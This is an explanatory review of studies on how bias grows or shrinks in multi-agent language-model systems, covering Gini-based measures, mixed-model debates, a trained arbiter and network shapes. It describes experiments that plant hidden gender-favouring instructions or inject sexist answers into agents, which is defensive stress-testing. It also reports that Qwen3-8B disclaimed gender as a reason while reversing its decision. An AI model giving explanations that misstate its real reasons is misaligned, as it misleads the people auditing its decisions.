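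Early results suggested that exchanging answers makes agents more biased. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) reports that communication between agents could amplify stereotypes more than threefold, and *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) found that agents with no predefined biases developed stereotypes as they interacted. Later studies found that communication sometimes amplified bias and sometimes dampened it.

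### Chains of agents that grow more confident

Current models give nearly everyone the same answer on DiscrimEval's 70 yes-or-no decisions. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) turned these decisions into a test called Discrim-Eval-Open, which describes three people of different ages, genders and races and asks which of them to prioritise. Each agent gives every person a probability, with the three adding up to 1, and explains its choice.

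In the simplest workflow, four copies of one model answer in turn, and each copy reads the reasons given by all the earlier ones. Li and colleagues measure how lopsided the probabilities are with the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality. They sort the k probabilities from smallest to largest and compute

G = Σ (2l − k − 1) × p₍l₎ / (k − 1)

where p₍l₎ is the l-th smallest. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the multipliers are −2, 0 and 2, so the sum is −0.4 + 0 + 1.2 = 0.8. Dividing by k − 1 = 2 gives 0.4. The paper's worked example arrives at 0.267 because it divides by k = 3. If the next agent answers 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the two versions give 0.6 and 0.4. Both show a rise of 50%, so the choice doesn't affect the paper's main measure, which is growth relative to the first agent.

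The paper's results fit the version that divides by 3. With three options, that version equals two thirds of the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities. DeepSeek-V3's first Gini coefficient, 0.133, therefore means that the probabilities of its most and least favoured candidates differed by 20 percentage points on average. By the fourth agent, the difference was 28 points.

The table compares this chain with a "fully connected" network, in which one agent judges first, four agents with assigned professions respond, and a sixth summarises.

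| Model | Chain, first agent | Chain, last agent | Change | Network, first agent | Network, last agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.133 | 0.186 | +39% | 0.121 | 0.184 | +52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.270 | 0.384 | +42% | 0.259 | 0.279 | +8% |
| Step-1 | 0.070 | 0.085 | +22% | 0.067 | 0.109 | +63% |
| GPT-4o | 0.077 | 0.109 | +41% | 0.065 | 0.140 | +117% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.099 | 0.163 | +65% | 0.086 | 0.171 | +100% |
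| GLM-4v | 0.151 | 0.194 | +29% | 0.151 | 0.297 | +97% |
| Qwen-Max | 0.140 | 0.212 | +52% | 0.138 | 0.191 | +38% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.149 | 0.119 | −20% | 0.092 | 0.131 | +41% |

Li and colleagues describe the growth of bias in the chain as consistent, but Gemini 1.5 Pro became less lopsided there. Its apparent amplification of bias in the network is mostly due to the baseline. It ended at about the same level in both workflows, but started much lower in the network, where the first agent was instructed to make fair and unbiased judgements.

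Giving the agents different professions didn't stop the growth. Adding a "reflector", an agent that evaluates the earlier analyses, helped temporarily. In both DeepSeek models, the reflector brought the Gini coefficient below the first agent's level, but the agent that wrote the final summary raised it again. Connecting four networks in a row increased the coefficient further, though more than half of the growth came from the first network in all four models tested. GPT-4o's coefficient rose from 0.067 to 0.133 after one network and to 0.160 after four.

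### Whether a confident choice is a biased one

The Gini coefficient treats an even split as unbiased, so it counts any confident choice as bias. Some of the paper's own examples support this objection.

In one example, three patients aged 50, 80 and 90 need the same kidney. The first agent gives the 50-year-old a probability of 80% and the last gives 90%, because younger patients generally live longer after a transplant. People disagree about whether age should count, but growing confidence in a medical argument isn't in itself evidence of prejudice. In another, only one of three job candidates has launched a diversity programme, and the agents cite this as a reason to prefer that candidate. In a third, the agents consider whether to suspend a user's account permanently. They put a 100-year-old woman first because her case seems the most ethically complex, so it is unclear whether the high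 probability helps or harms her.

The prompts also told the agents to consider age, race and gender, so the experiment shows what agents do when asked to weigh these attributes. Without that instruction, the agents might ignore them.

The objection has less force when the candidates are equally qualified. In a visa example, three salespeople have the same qualifications but differ in age, gender and name. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the 40-year-old a probability of 40% and the others 30% each. Li and colleagues then added a sentence saying that young people often achieve innovations. With that sentence added, the first agent gave the 40-year-old 60%, and the next three gave 70%. The applicants' qualifications don't justify that confidence. But the added sentence, which the paper calls neutral, is about age, and it caused more of the change than the later agents did.

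Even unjustified confidence creates a disparity only if it keeps favouring the same groups. If the agents gave one person a 70% probability in every scenario, but each group came first equally often, the Gini coefficient would be high and the demographic parity gap would be zero. Li and colleagues checked which groups were favoured in one workflow, a chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents. Its final choices favoured younger people, women and black people. They report only the last agent's choices, so the result shows a disparity but not whether the workflow widened it. A better test would rotate the ages, names and genders among the three descriptions and check whether the last agent's choices depend on group more strongly than the first agent's do.

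### Mixed groups that assess credit and income

In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by comparing agents' decisions with recorded outcomes. They took ten models from five companies and combined different ones into groups, usually of three. In two separate tasks, the agents predicted which of 763 German bank customers were a high credit risk and which of 488 people earned more than $50,000 a year.

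The groups debate in two formats. In the "memory" format, all agents read and add to one shared discussion. In "collective refinement", each agent writes a draft alone and then revises it after reading the others' drafts. The debate ends when all agents agree or after five rounds.

The table shows the accuracy gap between men and women, in percentage points, for three groups that the paper picked out from the income task.

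| Group | Members alone | Memory | Collective refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.9 |

The first two groups have members with similar gaps, but debate widened the gap in one and narrowed it in the other. Madigan and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict a group's bias from its members' bias.

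On the credit task, groups were seldom more biased than their most biased member. Eight groups, each run in two formats, produced 16 results. None of the 16 had a larger accuracy gap than the group's most biased member, and five had a smaller gap than its least biased member. The equalised odds gap, measured as the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, was larger than the most biased member's in four results and smaller than the least biased member's in five.

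The paper puts more weight on rare but large increases. It compares each group with each of its members separately. The accuracy gap fell by a median of 3% on income and 8% on credit, but in some comparisons it grew to several times its size. The gap in precision, the share of positive predictions that were correct, rose by a median of 6% on income and 10% on credit. The largest increases in the accuracy gap come partly from dividing by very small numbers. One credit group had an accuracy gap of 4.4 points, about seven times GPT-4o mini's 0.6 but below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 5.2. That increase matters much more to a bank that would otherwise have used GPT-4o mini alone than to one that would have used Gemini.

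Chance could also explain many of the differences. With 244 men and 244 women and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of an accuracy gap is about 3.6 points. The first income group exceeded its most biased member by only 1.8 and 2.1 points. Judging the same people in every condition reduces the noise in such comparisons, but probably not enough to rule out chance for differences this small. Madigan and colleagues say the cost of repeating the simulations limited their study.

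### A trained arbiter

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, made some agents biased on purpose, with hidden instructions to favour one gender in borderline cases. The agents predicted which students would fail a maths or Portuguese course. To see what the instruction changed, the researchers compared each group's predicted failure rate without it, b, and with it, r:

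shift = (b − r for the favoured group) + (r − b for the other group)

The first part of the shift is help to the favoured group, and the second is harm to the other. Suppose the instruction favours women, and the predicted failure rate falls from 30% to 20% for women and rises from 25% to 29% for men. The help is 10 points and the harm is 4, so the shift is 14. This excludes the 5-point gap that existed before the instruction. In the experiments, the instruction's effect was stronger in favour of women on the maths data and in favour of men on the Portuguese data. In both cases, most of the shift was help, so the agents mainly became more lenient towards the favoured group rather than harsher towards the other.

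The researchers compared three workflows. The first has one agent that predicts whether a student will fail. The second adds an agent that summarises patterns in the data for the predicting agent. The third also adds an arbiter, made up of a conventional statistical model trained on student records and a language model that acts as judge. If the predicting agent and the statistical model agree, the system uses the statistical model's probability. If they disagree, the judge decides.

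These are the shifts on the maths data, in percentage points, when the instruction favoured women.

| Model | One agent | Two agents, predictor biased | Two agents, both biased | With arbiter, predictor biased | With arbiter, all agents biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8 | 16.5 | 13.2 | 3.0 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.1 | 7.6 | 11.1 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 38.7 | 47.6 | 49.7 | 7.7 | 36.6 |
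| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29.0 | 12.5 | 16.1 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 29.6 | 18.3 | 22.6 | 4.4 | 14.3 |

When only the predictor had a biased instruction, the judge reduced the average shift by 74%. An instruction to the predictor can affect a student's result only if the predictor disagrees with the trained model and the judge sides with the predictor. When the judge had the same biased instruction, it was a much weaker check on the predictor, and the average reduction was only 30%. Overall accuracy stayed about the same.

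The shift doesn't show whether the arbiter makes the final predictions fair. Any disparity that the trained model learned from the student records would appear both with and without the instruction, so it would cancel out.

Wu and colleagues also conclude that interaction between agents amplifies bias beyond the sum of the agents' separate effects, but their results support this for only some models. In the two-agent workflow, biasing both agents produced a larger shift than the sum of the shifts from biasing each one separately for Claude and DeepSeek, but not for the other three models. With the arbiter, it did so for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Two biased agents produced a larger shift than one biased agent working alone in GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and a smaller one in the other three. The test set contained only about 79 maths students, so a few changed predictions can move these figures by several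 points.

### The shape of the network

The judge's importance suggests that a biased agent does more damage in some positions than in others. Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, tested this with groups of five identical agents, connected in five ways:

- In a chain, each agent sees only the previous agent's answer, and the last one decides.
- A cycle is a chain that returns to the first agent for the final decision.
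- In a star, a central agent consults four others and then decides.
- In a fully connected network, every agent sees all the others' answers, and the majority wins.
- A mesh is the same, except that each agent sees three others.

The agents predicted people's income, reoffending or hospital readmission. At chosen points, the researchers replaced an agent's answer with an openly sexist one that ignored the person's record. They then counted how many later decisions differed from a run without the replacement, and checked whether the changes went in the direction of the bias. They also compared runs without any replacement with each other, because some models' decisions often varied between runs anyway.

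Chains and cycles were the most vulnerable to biased answers. In Qwen3-8B, the most affected model, one biased answer widened the equal opportunity gap by up to 70 percentage points in a chain and 61 in a cycle. The largest increase in a fully connected network was 25 points, with four of the five agents biased. In the star, a biased answer from the centre changed about 27% of the other agents' decisions, while replacing the answers of one to three outer agents had almost no effect.

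A biased answer generally changed more decisions the closer it came to the end of a chain. For one of Google's Gemma models, replacing the first agent's answer changed 17% of later decisions, and replacing the fourth agent's changed 30%. In the cycle, though, about 14% of Qwen3-8B's final decisions changed when the fifth agent gave the sexist answer directly to the first, compared with about 28% when the bias came from the fourth agent and passed through the fifth. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that an agent can recognise open sexism but is more likely to miss it once another agent has paraphrased it.

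The comparison between network shapes isn't entirely even. In a chain, the biased answer is the only opinion the next agent sees, while in a fully connected network it is one of several. The dense networks also decide by majority vote, while the others leave the decision to one agent, so some of the dense networks' protection against bias comes from voting. In one mesh test with four biased agents, 10% of individual decisions changed, but only 5% of group decisions did.

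Models also responded differently to the bias. Some barely reacted, Qwen3-8B followed it, and one Gemma model moved in the opposite direction in chains and cycles. Another changed up to 20% of its final decisions in a chain, but the equal opportunity gap stayed nearly the same because the changes affected men and women similarly or cancelled out. An auditor who checked only that gap would have missed these changes.

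The agents' written reasons were also unreliable. Qwen3-8B sometimes explicitly rejected gender as a reason but reversed its decision anyway. It called a woman's education or investment gains insufficient evidence of a high income, although it had accepted the same evidence before it received the biased answer.

### When interaction amplifies bias and when it dampens it

These findings seem to conflict. Dense connections protected the groups in Chataigner and colleagues' experiments, but Li and colleagues found strong amplification in densely connected networks, and *The Social Cost of Intelligence* found that denser communication generally increased bias. The most likely explanation is that the bias had different sources. When one agent out of five gives a biased answer, the other four can outvote it, and more connections expose each agent to more unbiased answers. But more connections only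 reinforce a slight leaning that all the agents share because they are copies of the same model.

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains the second case with a model that physicists developed for magnets. Score each agent's choice as +1 for the option it is biased towards and −1 for the other, and let m be the group's average. In a large group, the average in the next round is

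m(next) = tanh((J × m + h) / T)

Here J is how strongly agents conform, h is each agent's own bias, and T is how random their answers are. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1.

Suppose J = 1, h = 0.05 and T = 0.5. An agent on its own picks the favoured option 55% of the time. Once the agents see each other's answers, the share rises to 65%, 80% and 93% over the next three rounds and settles at about 98%. With more randomness (T = 2), an agent on its own picks the favoured option 51% of the time, and the group settles at only 52.5%. The tipping point is J/T = 1, above which even a tiny bias grows into near-consensus. The change is more gradual in groups of three to ten agents.

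Okawa's experiments fit this pattern. When ten GPT-4.1 nano agents built share portfolios together at low randomness settings, they agreed within a round or two on portfolios dominated by US companies, and their returns were worse. More randomness prevented this. But it would be an awkward remedy for loan or hiring decisions, because it also makes an agent more likely to treat identical applicants differently.

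Mixing different models is more practical. Okawa found that it makes the tipping point less abrupt. In a test by Li and colleagues, mixing two models was better than using only the worse one but not better than using only the better one. The Gini coefficient rose by 104% when a series of networks used only GPT-4o mini, by 20% when it used only DeepSeek-R1 and by 44% when it used both. Madigan and colleagues' groups were also all mixed, and their gaps on the credit task usually stayed within or below the range of their members' gaps.

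Other safeguards concern the order in which agents speak. Chataigner and colleagues suggest having agents decide independently before they see other answers, and taking particular care with the agent at the centre of a star or near the end of a chain. In their fully connected networks, a biased answer had less effect on an agent's next decision if the agent had already made a decision of its own before seeing it.

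None of these four studies of decisions about people (Li et al., Madigan et al., Wu et al. and Chataigner et al.) used counterfactual pairs. Running the same pairs of applicants, identical except for name, several times through one agent and through the whole workflow would show whether the workflow's decisions depend more on the name than the single agent's do.
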